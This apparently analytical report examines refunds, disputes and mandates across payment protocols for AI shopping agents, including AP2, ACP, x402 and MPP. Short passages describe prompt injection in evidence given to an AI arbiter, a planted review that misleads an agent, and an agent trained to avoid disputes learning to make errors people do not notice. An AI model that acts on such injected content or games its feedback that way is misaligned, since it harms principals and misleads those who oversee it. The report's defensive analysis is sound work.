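Escrow keeps money out of use. An agent with a prepaid balance of $500 can't buy anything else while the hotel payment is pending. A hold of a few minutes hardly matters, but a six-week hold while a handmade table is built would.

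Sellers may wait much longer than buyers because the operator wants to be sure that sellers can pay refunds. In the draft's example settings, the operator keeps 5% of each sale in reserve until the refund period ends and delays the rest by a week. Under these settings, a hotel selling $10,000 worth of rooms a day would have about $65,000 in delayed payments and, with a 30-day refund period, another $15,000 in reserve. Escrow therefore gives up much of the speed of a stablecoin payment, and Base's own announcement says that the difference between having money now and next week can be "existential" for some businesses.

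The operator's guarantee can also slow sales because it limits how much refundable business each seller may have outstanding. The draft's example limit is $250,000, and the same hotel would have $300,000 in sales within a 30-day refund period. Under one of the draft's formulas, the operator would have to stop issuing offers for the hotel. Another formula subtracts the reserve and the delayed payments first, so the hotel could continue.

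Unpaid holds are another drawback. The hotel's system holds a room as soon as an agent asks for a price, so an agent that compares twenty hotels makes twenty rooms unavailable to others, although it will book at most one. The holds end when the offers expire, after perhaps 15 minutes. But if thousands of agents compare hotels before a popular festival, hotels with unbooked rooms may appear full to people trying to book.

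Arbiters cost money and make mistakes. A wrong decision can deny a buyer a refund or an honest seller payment. Paying for a careful decision makes sense for a $500 room but not for small purchases. The median agent had received only 70 cents in total among the agents on Base whose direct x402 payments Xiong and colleagues could identify. An AI arbiter would be cheaper, but the buyer or seller could hide a prompt injection in the evidence they submit.

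The operator's discretion may be the hardest drawback to reduce. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, the operator runs the connector, signs the receipt, decides when to capture and carries out refunds. It earns its fee, $7.50 on the hotel room, only if it captures the payment rather than voiding it. Mohammadkhani and colleagues answer that an operator who captures without a real booking has signed a false receipt and may have to pay the refund from its own pool. This should deter an operator that wants to stay in business. But the operator also enforces most of the limits meant to keep that pool large enough, and after a capture the buyer can't start a refund without the operator.

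## What agent payment protocols do about refunds and disputes

A card issuer or an arbiter can decide a dispute fairly only with evidence of what the buyer agreed to. The shop's records are usually enough when a person shops online, since that person saw and confirmed the order, but when an agent shops, there also needs to be a record of what its principal told it to buy. Several groups of companies have therefore written agent payment protocols, which are common formats for the messages that agents, sellers and payment companies exchange during a purchase.

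Under four agent payment protocols (the Agent Payments Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol), the seller or the payment rail determines whether the buyer gets the money back. Some of these protocols produce detailed signed records, while others do little more than move the money.

### The mandates in AP2's first version

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It adds digitally signed records, called mandates, to a purchase that the buyer pays for by card or another method, but it doesn't move the money itself. Only the holder of a secret key can make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

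Version 0.1 of AP2 had three kinds of mandate:

- The cart mandate is for a buyer who is present at the time of purchase. The merchant prepares it and signs the cart as a promise to fulfil the order. The buyer then signs it, typically with a key stored in the hardware of a phone. It lists the exact products, the delivery address, the price and the payment method.
- The intent mandate is for a buyer who will be absent. The agent writes it and the buyer signs it. It can name product categories or specific items, acceptable payment methods and an expiry time, and it includes the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language.
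- The payment mandate is for the card network and the issuer. It signals that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

The cart mandate includes any refund conditions, and the intent mandate can require that the purchase be refundable. A principal could therefore ask for a refundable air fare and later use the airline's signed terms as evidence if the airline denied offering one.

The sample records in the same document are less complete. The cart, for a $120 pair of trainers, contains no refund terms. The payment mandate has a refund period of 30, presumably in days, but no conditions, so it doesn't specify whether the buyer can return worn shoes or who pays the postage.

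Version 0.1 of AP2 supported pull payments such as credit and debit cards and left push payments for later. The stated reason was to begin with the most common uses. AP2's supporters may also have had disputes in mind, because the protocol deliberately stays close to the card networks' existing dispute process. A merchant that contests a chargeback already submits evidence to the issuer, and can include a signed mandate with it. Most instant bank transfers have no comparable stage at which anyone would review the mandate.

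### The wrong shoes, with and without approval

AP2's first version lists six kinds of dispute and the evidence that would help to settle each:

| What went wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The buyer made the purchase but later calls it fraud | The cart or intent mandate that the buyer signed |
| The agent chose the wrong item and the buyer approved it | The signed cart mandate, which shows the wrong item |
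| The agent bought something outside the buyer's instructions | Differences between the intent mandate and the order |
| The merchant never delivered | A valid mandate and proof of payment, with no proof of shipping |
| A fraudster took over the buyer's account | Security data from the login and the signing |
| Someone altered the order on its way to the merchant | Signatures that no longer match the order |

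The specification introduces this list as a guide to how liability could be allocated, but the list has no column for who pays. The specification adds that every payment network will set its own liability rules and that the list is "not a binding contract of any kind".

AP2 gives the example of a principal who wants red shoes and an agent that picks blue ones. If the agent shows the principal a cart containing the blue shoes and the principal signs it, the shop has strong evidence that it sold what the principal agreed to buy. But the signature doesn't show whether the principal noticed the colour. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so some people will probably sign carts they have barely looked at.

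Suppose the principal signed an intent mandate for red shoes, and the agent bought another colour while the principal was asleep. Comparing the mandate with the order would show the mistake. Without the mandate, the agent provider could claim that the principal had never mentioned a colour. But if a court applied the rule on relatives who overspend with a borrowed credit card, the principal could still owe the money.

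The seller might share some of the blame, because under version 0.1 of AP2 it sees the intent mandate before it accepts the order. In AP2's example, a buyer wants two concert tickets as close to the main stage as possible, for at most $1,000. The seller has three kinds of seat that fit. It can require the buyer to come back and choose, or it can supply the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. If it supplies the cheapest and the buyer is disappointed, it's hard to say whether the agent, the seller or the vague instruction caused the problem. A seller who asks every time will have fewer returns but will lose sales when buyers don't reply.

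AP2 is designed to hold the user, merchant or issuer accountable in the vast majority of cases, and the AI agent only when one of its important decisions was wrong. Its only example of an agent being accountable is when a fraudster takes it over. An agent that buys blue shoes when told to buy red ones might also qualify. But an agent has no money of its own, so the principal would have to claim against the agent provider, and the protocol does not oblige the provider to pay.

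### Version 0.2 and the absent buyer

The first version of AP2 described purchases made while the buyer is absent but postponed full support for them. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, adds that support. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the cart and intent mandates with a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and keeps a payment mandate, which covers how it pays. Either mandate can be open, which sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, which authorizes a specific order.

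When the principal will be absent, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates. These can list acceptable items and merchants, a budget and the permitted payment methods. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. The principal reads the drafts on a screen that ordinary program code controls, then signs them.
3. The agent later assembles an order, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
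4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the principal's limits and supplies a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the order against the limits on what the agent may buy, then takes the payment.
7. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample in which the principal lets an agent buy one pair of gold women's shoes in size 9 from one shop within an hour. The agent signs for a $199 pair 19 seconds after the permission begins.

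Most importantly, the merchant must now compare the order with the principal's limits before the sale. If the list of acceptable items contains only red shoes, the merchant's software must reject blue ones. Under version 0.1 the same mistake could become a dispute, but now the order should fail, so nobody needs a refund. If the limits leave something unresolved, the merchant or credential provider can return an error that brings the principal back to approve the final order.

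This works well for purchases that a list of product numbers can describe. Version 0.2 defines two limits on the contents of an order, one for merchants and one for items, and neither covers "close to the main stage." Developers can add new kinds of limit, but they have to specify exactly how a program should test them, so someone would first have to turn the phrase into a list of seating sections.

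The agent also chooses the product numbers when it drafts the open mandates. If it enters the number for the blue shoes by mistake and the principal signs without noticing, every later check will pass. The wrong item then counts as approved, even though the principal never saw the final order.

Version 0.2 of AP2 does less than its predecessor to standardize refund terms. They are now part of the merchant's record of the order, and AP2 leaves the contents of that record to the shopping protocol it is used with. The sample order includes "30-day returns", but neither of the two limits AP2 defines concerns refunds. A principal who wants only refundable hotel rooms would need another kind of limit or a list of the product numbers for refundable rates. The signed receipts can report success or an error but have no status for a later refund.

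Messages about refunds come instead from the protocol around AP2. AP2 works most closely with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of the shopping process. Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* lists refunds, returns, credits, price adjustments, disputes and cancellations among the changes a merchant can report through UCP. The agent's side learns from these reports what has happened to the money, but the reports don't move it. Under UCP, AP2 mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them, so many purchases may have no mandate.

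### Who can produce the mandates in a dispute

Version 0.2 splits the evidence to protect the buyer's privacy. The merchant receives the checkout mandate, which lists the shoes. The credential provider, card network and payment processor receive the payment mandate, which shows the amount and how the agent paid. The payment mandate also contains a fingerprint of the order, which the network can use to confirm that two documents belong together but not to find out the colour of the shoes.

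In a dispute, someone first has to bring the two halves together. The AP2 specification describes how to recompute the fingerprint, check the signatures and match each receipt to its mandate. If the checks pass, the documents show what the principal and each company saw. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the documents or how a bank should request them, but it notes that an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful.

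According to the specification, the agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate, but both could have reasons to delay. If the principal blames the agent for buying blue shoes, the agent provider holds evidence against itself, and the merchant would prefer to keep the sale. A principal making a large purchase would be wise to save a copy of whatever they sign.

Returns may also be awkward. Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* criticizes AP2 for tying the buyer's identity to a device, whereas a shopper today can return an online purchase in a store with a receipt and photo identification. It adds that AP2 defines no way for a consumer to start a return or dispute without an agent. This is a fair criticism, but customers can still go to the shop's returns desk, and cardholders still have the right to phone the bank. Massar also expects merchants to create procedures for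 exceptions. A customer who had lost their phone would have trouble if the shop insisted on seeing the original mandate.

### Security problems and the fixes in version 0.2

Because an attacker can deceive a language model, version 0.2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires ordinary code to carry out every check and prohibits a language model from controlling the screen on which the principal signs. If the agent changes the price or address after the merchant has signed the order, the signature no longer matches.

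Version 0.1 of the specification warned that criminals could misuse a payment token issued long before the purchase. Version 0.2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also requires a type of signature that differs each time. Otherwise, someone who saw only the fingerprint of an order might work out its contents by testing likely purchases, even though the records are split to keep such details private.

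Duplicate orders are harder to prevent. An agent with permission to buy one pair of shoes could present the same permission to two shops. Version 0.2 forbids the agent to try again until it receives a signed rejection of the first attempt. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, although the specification otherwise assumes that the agent may misbehave. A credential provider could enforce the rule more reliably by recording which permissions an agent has used and refusing to issue a second token for the same one.

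None of these measures prevents the agent from being misled into a bad purchase within the limits. Suppose the principal allows two shops and a budget of $150, and a planted review persuades the agent to pay $145 at one shop for an item the other sells for $110. Because every signature is valid and the order meets every limit, the mandate would help the shop defend the sale.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance

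Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys. Two of the alliance's working groups, on agent authentication and on payments, will continue to develop the standard. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog dates the alliance's announcement to 26 May 2026. The donation may have come earlier, because AP2's documentation links to the same Google post for both the donation and version 0.2.

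A shared standard should make the records easier to use in disputes. Without one, an issuer might have to learn one format for Google's agents and another for Mastercard's, and small issuers might not bother. A shared standard could also help a card network write a rule such as "the merchant wins if the mandate is valid and the order matches it". But the FIDO Alliance sets technical standards and doesn't run a payment network, so Visa, Mastercard and the issuers would still have to decide how much a valid mandate counts in a dispute, within whatever limits the law sets.

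### The merchant's role in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Stripe and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which uses a delegated payment token to limit what a shop can charge. The shop remains the merchant of record, meaning it sells to the buyer in its own name and takes payment through its own processor. The shop therefore handles any refunds and chargebacks, and the company behind the agent can offer shopping without becoming the seller.

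The protocol's summary lists commands to create, update, view, complete and cancel a checkout. Cancelling stops an order before the buyer pays. The summary lists no command for requesting a refund after payment, so the principal or the agent has to use the shop's usual channels.

Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* describes the messages a merchant sends to update ChatGPT about an order once it exists. In the API's simpler format, a refund entry contains an amount and one of two methods, the original payment method or store credit. If an agent picked the wrong shop and the refund is store credit, the shop keeps the money and the principal has to find something else to buy there.

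Later versions of the protocol are more detailed. pkg.go.dev's *acpwebhook* (2026), which documents code from the payments company SumUp, follows the 17 April 2026 revision. It lists refunds, credits, returns, exchanges, price adjustments, cancellations and disputes (including chargebacks). Each entry has a status, such as pending, completed or failed, and the merchant can add a reason and name the affected items.

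The protocol's sample order is for $99 running shoes, plus $5 for delivery and $8.60 in tax, for a total of $112.60. If the principal returned the shoes and the merchant kept the delivery charge, the merchant would report a refund of $107.60, first as pending and then as completed. The order would still show the original total, with the refunded amount next to it. If the merchant refused the refund and the principal won a chargeback, the merchant could report that as a dispute.

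xpay's *ACP*, a page from a software vendor, claims that refunds and disputes are outside the protocol. The vendor may have been describing an earlier version, or it may mean that the protocol can't carry out a refund. The messages clearly can report one, but the shop's processor has to move the money.

These updates could still be valuable, because card disputes often leave out the agent provider. Under this protocol, the provider could count refunds for each kind of purchase and see that, say, 12% of shoe orders placed through its agent are returned. That would work only if merchants sent the updates reliably and gave useful reasons. If the only reason given is "return", the provider can't tell whether the agent chose badly or the shoes fell apart.

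As evidence, the messages are weaker than AP2's mandates. The merchant signs each one with a secret it shares with OpenAI, which lets OpenAI confirm that the merchant sent it. But OpenAI could have produced the same signature, so an outsider can't use it to prove which of them wrote the message. The messages also record the order but not the principal's instructions. If the agent bought blue shoes, they can't show whether the principal asked for that color.

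OpenAI withdrew its Instant Checkout pilot, so it is unclear how much the protocol will be used for purchases inside ChatGPT. Fynd (2026), a commerce software company, writes that OpenAI now focuses on helping people find products, although some merchants may still offer checkout.

### Why a basic x402 payment is final

x402 takes its name from a web status code, 402, which stands for "Payment Required". A basic purchase has five steps:

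1. The agent requests something from a website, such as a weather forecast.
2. The website replies with code 402, a price, a token such as USDC, and the blockchain address to pay.
3. The agent signs a transfer of that exact amount to that address and repeats its request with the signed transfer attached.
4. The website, or a payment service working for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
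5. The website returns the forecast and a confirmation of payment.

For the principal, this is a push payment, even though the seller's side submits the transfer, as in a pull payment. The agent has already fixed the amount and the recipient, and it hasn't given the seller any credentials for taking more money later. Once the blockchain has confirmed the transfer, the money is in the seller's wallet, and no bank is responsible for returning it if the seller doesn't. The escrow extensions change this by holding the money before it goes to the seller.

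The basic scheme also lacks A402's link between payment and delivery, so if the server crashes after step 4, even an honest seller has to notice the failure and send a refund as a new transfer.

The blockchain keeps a public record of the amount, the time and the two addresses. It doesn't contain the agent's request or the seller's answer, so a principal who wants to show that a forecast never arrived needs the agent's logs or the seller's. *x402-refund-receipt* (Hopley, 2026) proposes a standard receipt for refunds after settlement, which would record whether the seller returned all of the money, returned part of it or refused. The draft is one person's proposal and expires in December 2026 unless someone renews it. A receipt for a refusal could help a buyer warn others, but it wouldn't compel the seller to give a refund.

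AP2 mandates can accompany x402 payments. AP2 version 0.2 allows for methods that push money to the merchant, and its documentation includes sample code for an agent that pays by x402 while its principal is away. The mandate gives the principal far better evidence than x402 provides alone. But AP2's dispute process assumes that a card network, wallet company or public authority will examine the evidence and decide, and with a direct stablecoin payment there may be nobody to do this. The principal could send the mandate to the seller, or take it to court if they can find out who the seller is.

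Most x402 payments are too small to justify going to court. The roughly 100 million early payments, not all of which may have reflected real demand, averaged about 24 cents each. If 1% of them, of average size, had bought nothing, buyers would have lost about $240,000 in total, though no buyer would have lost enough to make complaining worthwhile.

### Refunds on each rail of the Machine Payments Protocol

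Stripe and Tempo, the developer of a payments blockchain, wrote the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments* dates its launch to 18 March 2026. The exchange resembles x402's. Stripe's *MPP* explains that the seller's server answers a request with code 402 and the payment details, and the agent then authorizes the payment and repeats the request. Unlike x402, MPP also accepts cards, and this is the difference that matters most for refunds.

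MPP's *Refunds* states plainly that the protocol has no dedicated refund procedure. What happens depends on how the agent paid.

With a card, the agent gets a limited payment token from Stripe, and the seller uses it to create an ordinary Stripe payment. MPP's *Stripe* explains that the seller then delivers the purchase with a receipt that refers to this payment. The seller can refund the payment through Stripe's usual system. The MPP documents don't discuss chargebacks, but the principal should have the same rights as with other card purchases, since the card network and issuer are still involved.

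A single stablecoin payment, which MPP calls a charge, goes to the seller immediately. Any refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make. Stripe's *Stablecoin payments* states that sellers can refund all or part of such a payment but that Stripe doesn't support disputes. Under Stripe's legal terms, also titled *Stablecoin Payments*, nobody can cancel, modify or reverse a transaction after submitting it to Stripe.

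Stripe justifies the lack of disputes by arguing that customers must authenticate each payment with their bank, which makes fraud and unrecognized payments unlikely. This argument doesn't fit an agent that signs with its own wallet key, because a prompt injection can lead the agent to authenticate a payment that its principal may not recognize.

MPP's third method, the session, suits an agent that makes many small requests. The agent deposits money in a payment channel, which reserves the money on Tempo's blockchain without giving it to the seller. With each request, the agent sends a signed voucher for the total owed so far. Suppose it deposits $10 and makes 300 requests at one cent each. The seller closes the channel with the last voucher and receives $3, and the other $7 returns to the agent. If the seller never claims anything, the agent gets the whole $10 back after the session ends.

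MPP describes this as a built-in refund mechanism, which is true of the unspent $7. It protects an agent that deposited too much or dealt with a seller who disappeared. But if the agent spent the $3 on data about the wrong city, it can't take the vouchers back. The seller can correct a mistake without a separate transfer by claiming less than the full $3, but this is again the seller's decision.

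Sessions also leave a less detailed payment record. For a single charge, MPP's software normally stores an identifier that links the payment to the seller's request for money. For a session, Stripe records the amount of each settlement without such an identifier. The 300 requests in the example could therefore appear as one entry for $3, and anyone trying to find out which ten answers were wrong would have to check the agent's or the seller's logs.

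MPP advises sellers to send blockchain refunds only to the address that made the payment and never to ask the buyer for another one. Otherwise, a criminal could pose as the buyer and collect the refund. But if a thief has stolen the key to the agent's wallet, the refund would go to the thief. And if the agent is faulty, the refund puts money back where the agent can spend it again.

The same page tells sellers to handle refunds promptly because refunds avoid costly disputes. That reason is strong for card payments, which can become chargebacks, but much weaker for stablecoin payments, which can't be disputed. A seller who wants repeat customers will probably give refunds anyway, but an agent that buys from a stranger once has little to bargain with.

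A seller can accept both cards and stablecoins. An agent buying a $5 market report would receive the same file with either, but if it paid in USDC, its principal could not request a chargeback. A principal could keep that option for larger purchases by requiring the agent to use a card above a certain price.

Agents can't pay by card for very small purchases, so they have to use payment systems where nobody can force a refund. Stripe's *Machine payments* sets a minimum of 50 cents for card payments and one cent for stablecoins, and sessions can charge fractions of a cent per request. The average early x402 payment was below the card minimum.

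### What a mandate is worth on each rail

Suppose an agent buys a $120 pair of blue shoes although its principal signed a mandate for red ones. The shop's software never compared the order with the mandate, even though version 0.2 requires it to, and the shop refuses to take the shoes back. If the agent paid by card, the principal can send the mandate to the issuer and argue that the shop ignored a limit it had received. The issuer might accept this and start a chargeback, but no published rule requires it to. If the agent paid in USDC, the principal has the same proof, but the shop keeps the $120 unless it agrees to a refund or a court orders one.

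A mandate can prove what the principal authorized, but it doesn't return any money by itself, so it helps in a dispute only if someone with power over the payment is willing to read it. It can be more useful before the payment, when a merchant or credential provider can check the order against the mandate's limits and refuse an order that exceeds them.

| Protocol | Who signs what | Rail | Who can return the money | Evidence that remains |
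|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 0.1 | The merchant signs the cart, and the buyer signs the cart or intent mandate | Cards and other pull payments | The merchant, or the card network through a chargeback | Mandates with the order or the buyer's instructions, and any refund conditions |
| AP2 0.2 | The buyer signs the order or limits on it. An agent acting alone signs the final order. The merchant signs the order record | Any, including cards and x402 | The merchant, or the rail if it allows reversals | Linked mandates and receipts, split between the merchant's side and the payment companies |
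| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The merchant signs order updates with a shared secret | Mainly cards, through the merchant's processor | The merchant, or the card network through a chargeback | Order history with refunds, returns and disputes |
| x402, basic scheme | The agent signs an exact transfer | Stablecoins on a blockchain | Only the seller | A public record of the transfer, and any logs |
| MPP, card | The agent presents a limited payment token | Cards, through Stripe | The seller, or the card network through a chargeback | A receipt and Stripe's payment record |
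| MPP, stablecoin charge | The agent signs a transfer | Tempo or Solana | Only the seller | A receipt, the blockchain record and usually an identifier for the request |
| MPP, session | The agent signs a voucher for each request | A payment channel on Tempo | Unclaimed money returns automatically, and only the seller can return the rest | Vouchers, receipts and a record of each settlement |

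## Whether these protections keep an agent's spending low-stakes

A small budget limits the size of each mistake an agent can make, and a card with chargeback rights gives the principal some chance of getting the money back. These protections make the agent's spending safer for the principal, but whether it is low-stakes also depends on who bears the loss and what the agent bought.

### Two $400 mistakes on three rails

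Suppose an agent pays an honest shop $400 for the wrong desk chair, and later pays $400 to a fake shop that never sends anything. The principal is a US consumer who gave the agent permission to pay, and neither payment goes through escrow. Returning the chair costs $20 in postage.

| Rail | Wrong chair from an honest shop | Payment to a fake shop |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $380 within a few weeks if the shop accepts the return, otherwise probably nothing. The principal pays the postage, and the shop bears any loss on resale | $400 if the issuer accepts a claim for non-delivery, at most 90 days after the complaint. The fraudster's acquirer bears the loss if he has vanished |
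| Instant bank transfer | The same | Probably nothing, unless the money is still in the fraudster's account and his bank returns it. The principal bears the loss |
| Stablecoin | The same | Probably nothing, unless someone freezes the tokens in time or the fraudster returns them. The principal bears the loss |

If an agent buys the wrong chair, the payment rail makes almost no difference, because the shop kept its side of the agreement and can refuse a refund whichever rail was used. American Express's planned cover for agent errors could change this for its cardholders. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes that cover as already available, but in April American Express was still developing the specification for registering the agents it would cover.

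The payment rails differ in how often the principal recovers money from a fake shop. Suppose, using invented percentages, that principals recover payments to fraudsters 90% of the time by card, 10% by instant transfer and 2% by stablecoin. Suppose also that honest shops accept 80% of returns and that an unwanted chair is worth nothing to the principal. On average, the wrong chair then costs the principal $96 on every rail, while the fake shop costs $40 by card, $360 by instant transfer and $392 by stablecoin.

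If one mistake in ten involves a fraudster, the average mistake costs about $90 by card, $122 by instant transfer and $126 by stablecoin. If half do, the figures are $68, $228 and $244. So the payment method matters much more for an agent that is easy to deceive than for one that just tends to pick the wrong product.

A UK principal who paid the fake shop by instant transfer might do much better, if the fraud reimbursement scheme covers deceived agents.

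### The case for calling it low-stakes

A spending cap limits what the agent can lose before someone stops it, and refunds and chargebacks recover part of the loss. Each complaint also reveals an error, so the principal can then stop the agent or the provider can retrain the model.

A provider with many customers can also learn about faults faster than any one customer can. Suppose a fault spoils one purchase in 1,000. A principal who makes one purchase a day would encounter it about once every three years. A provider with 10,000 such customers would see about ten cases a day. If it took a week to fix the fault, about 70 purchases would go wrong. With a $100 limit on each purchase, they would cost at most $7,000, or 70 cents per customer, before any refunds.

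Some evidence suggests that better training reduces agents' shopping errors. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows an agent eight products and records which one it buys. In some tests only one choice was correct. The newest models almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time, while the newer GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

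The argument that these protections keep an agent's spending low-stakes seems broadly right for an agent that buys household goods with a limited card. It is less convincing for other kinds of agents, and for harm to people other than the principal.

### Losses that move to someone else

When the cardholder wins the dispute over the fake shop, the $400 loss moves from the principal to the acquirer. Nobody has recovered anything from the fraudster, and several people have spent time on the dispute. The chargeback therefore removes nearly all of the financial harm if the U in Christiano's bound includes only the principal's interests, but hardly any if it includes everyone's.

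The best argument for moving a loss to another party is that it can prevent later losses. An acquirer that pays for its merchants' frauds has reason to check merchants before giving them accounts. By the same reasoning, the agent provider should pay for the agent's errors, since only the provider can retrain it. Moving a loss can also reduce hardship, because a bank can absorb $400 more easily than someone who needed it for rent.

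It is unclear how often a user could make the provider pay. According to Goodwin, each case will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A user who picked "refundable fares only" from a menu has a good claim if the agent bought a non-refundable one. Purchases are harder to judge when nobody mentioned the disputed detail. A legal analysis on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized": the principal delegated some authority to a genuine agent but never meant to allow this result. It suggests that the parties should agree in advance on who will bear the loss.

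Companies may be able to negotiate their contracts with agent platforms. Wagner and Mushahwar advise them to check whether those contracts assign responsibility for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and whether they can obtain the agent's logs. Consumers will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.

Insurance spreads the loss further. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that some standard policies now exclude all AI-related losses, while others can, for an extra premium, cover losses from an AI system that orders too much stock. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy from January 2027. The policy could cover misdirected transactions, runaway charges for AI usage, and agents that exceed their authority.

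Older insurance policies are often poorly suited to agents. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorized access, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. An agent provider's liability cover may not help either. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), which discusses agents that attack other companies, notes that errors-and-omissions insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, so the claimant has to show what the operator did wrong. Even a policy that covers AI may pay little. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

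Insurers can also reduce losses. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a company's AI models for vulnerabilities before it agrees to cover them. That gives the company a reason to fix its models before anything goes wrong.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $400 to an agent's error in a given year. If the errors are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $40,000 every year, or $4 per customer. If all the agents share a model that fails for everyone at once in one year out of a hundred, the average is still $40,000 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $4 million in a year when the model fails.

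Insurers worry that one AI error could harm many customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks the industry can absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. Some insurers exclude such events from coverage.

Simultaneous errors by many agents could also overwhelm dispute departments. Visa had 106 million disputes in 2025, or about 290,000 a day. If ten million agents each made one bad purchase on the same day and every principal complained, that would be about five weeks' worth of disputes. The card system as a whole could perhaps clear them within the legal deadline of 90 days, but a single bank whose customers mostly used the faulty agent might not.

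How similar are the errors of different agents? Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, let agents built on one small language model bet on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between two agents' errors, r, was about 0.70. They converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

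With r at 0.70, either ten or a thousand agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A principal who asks nine more copies of the same model to check a purchase therefore gets little extra protection. Mixing models from different families lowered r to about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The experiment used questions about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more similar than they would be in shopping.

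A second provider may also help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

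But shopping agents don't all choose the same products. When Allouah and colleagues offered eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The larger risk may be a sudden change within one model. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row. If every customer received such an update overnight, their agents would all start making the same new error at once.

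Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, draw a much stronger conclusion from shared models in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their mathematical models, a shared AI model creates a minimum level of risk that persists however many agents there are. Neither monitoring nor reversal can remove this minimum, which falls only if someone prevents the dangerous action or makes the agents less dependent on one model.

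The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. Part of its result also follows from assuming that review cannot stop the irreversible action in time. That assumption is fair for an agent with an unrestricted stablecoin wallet, but much less so for a card payment that the shop hasn't yet captured. The paper therefore seems to strengthen the case for caps and approved payees more than it weakens the case for relying on refunds.

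The best reply to this difficulty is that a provider can also fix a shared fault in every agent at once. It can try an update on 1% of its customers first, and it can stop every agent if something goes wrong. These measures work well against a faulty update but less well against a prompt injection on a popular website, which could reach all the customers on the same day. Stopping every agent also causes harm, because if a provider switches off a million agents, some will miss rent payments. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that relying on a few model and cloud providers creates single points of failure.

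For now, the limited use of shopping agents, which Fortune noted in April 2026, also limits the damage.

### Disputes as training data

Christiano's argument depends on errors becoming training data quickly. Fraud researchers have long experience of learning from disputes, and it is mostly discouraging. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that a chargeback request generally arrives nearly a month after the purchase. Some cardholders never notice the fraud, and others request chargebacks for reasons other than fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) found that reliable fraud labels arrive weeks or months late and are systematically incomplete.

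The delay can make a bad update look harmless. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft's fraud system recorded each purchase as honest until a chargeback arrived. Suppose a shopping agent's provider does the same, and an update doubles the rate of wrong purchases from 5% to 10%. If half of all disputes take more than a month to arrive, then after a month the provider has received only half of the new version's disputes. That is about as many as the old version caused in total, so the update seems to have changed nothing.

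False and missing complaints add to the problem. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases and 50 are wrong, its principals might dispute 20 of the wrong ones, along with ten good ones that they regret or want for free. A third of the complaints would then be misleading, and 30 of the 50 errors would look like successes in the data. An agent trained only to avoid disputes might learn to make mistakes that people don't notice or that are too cheap to complain about.

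A competent provider could fix much of this. It could compare the first month of the new version with the first month of the old one, which would reveal the doubling immediately. Li, Liu and their colleagues developed a more elaborate method that combines older, complete records with recent, incomplete ones, and that estimated current conditions more accurately in tests on Microsoft's data. The provider could also check for errors without waiting for disputes, by paying people to review a random sample of purchases or by testing each version in a mock shop where the right answer is known.

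This reply is quite convincing, but it changes the argument. The errors are found because the provider looks for them, and the right to a refund contributes much less than it did in the case for low stakes. Whoever does a random check must also know what the principal wanted, which is hard to determine when the instruction was "find me a nice chair".

### What a refund can't return

Some purchases have effects that don't depend on their price. Suppose an agent pays a data broker $3 for a person's home address and passes it to an angry customer. The broker can refund the $3, but the customer still has the address.

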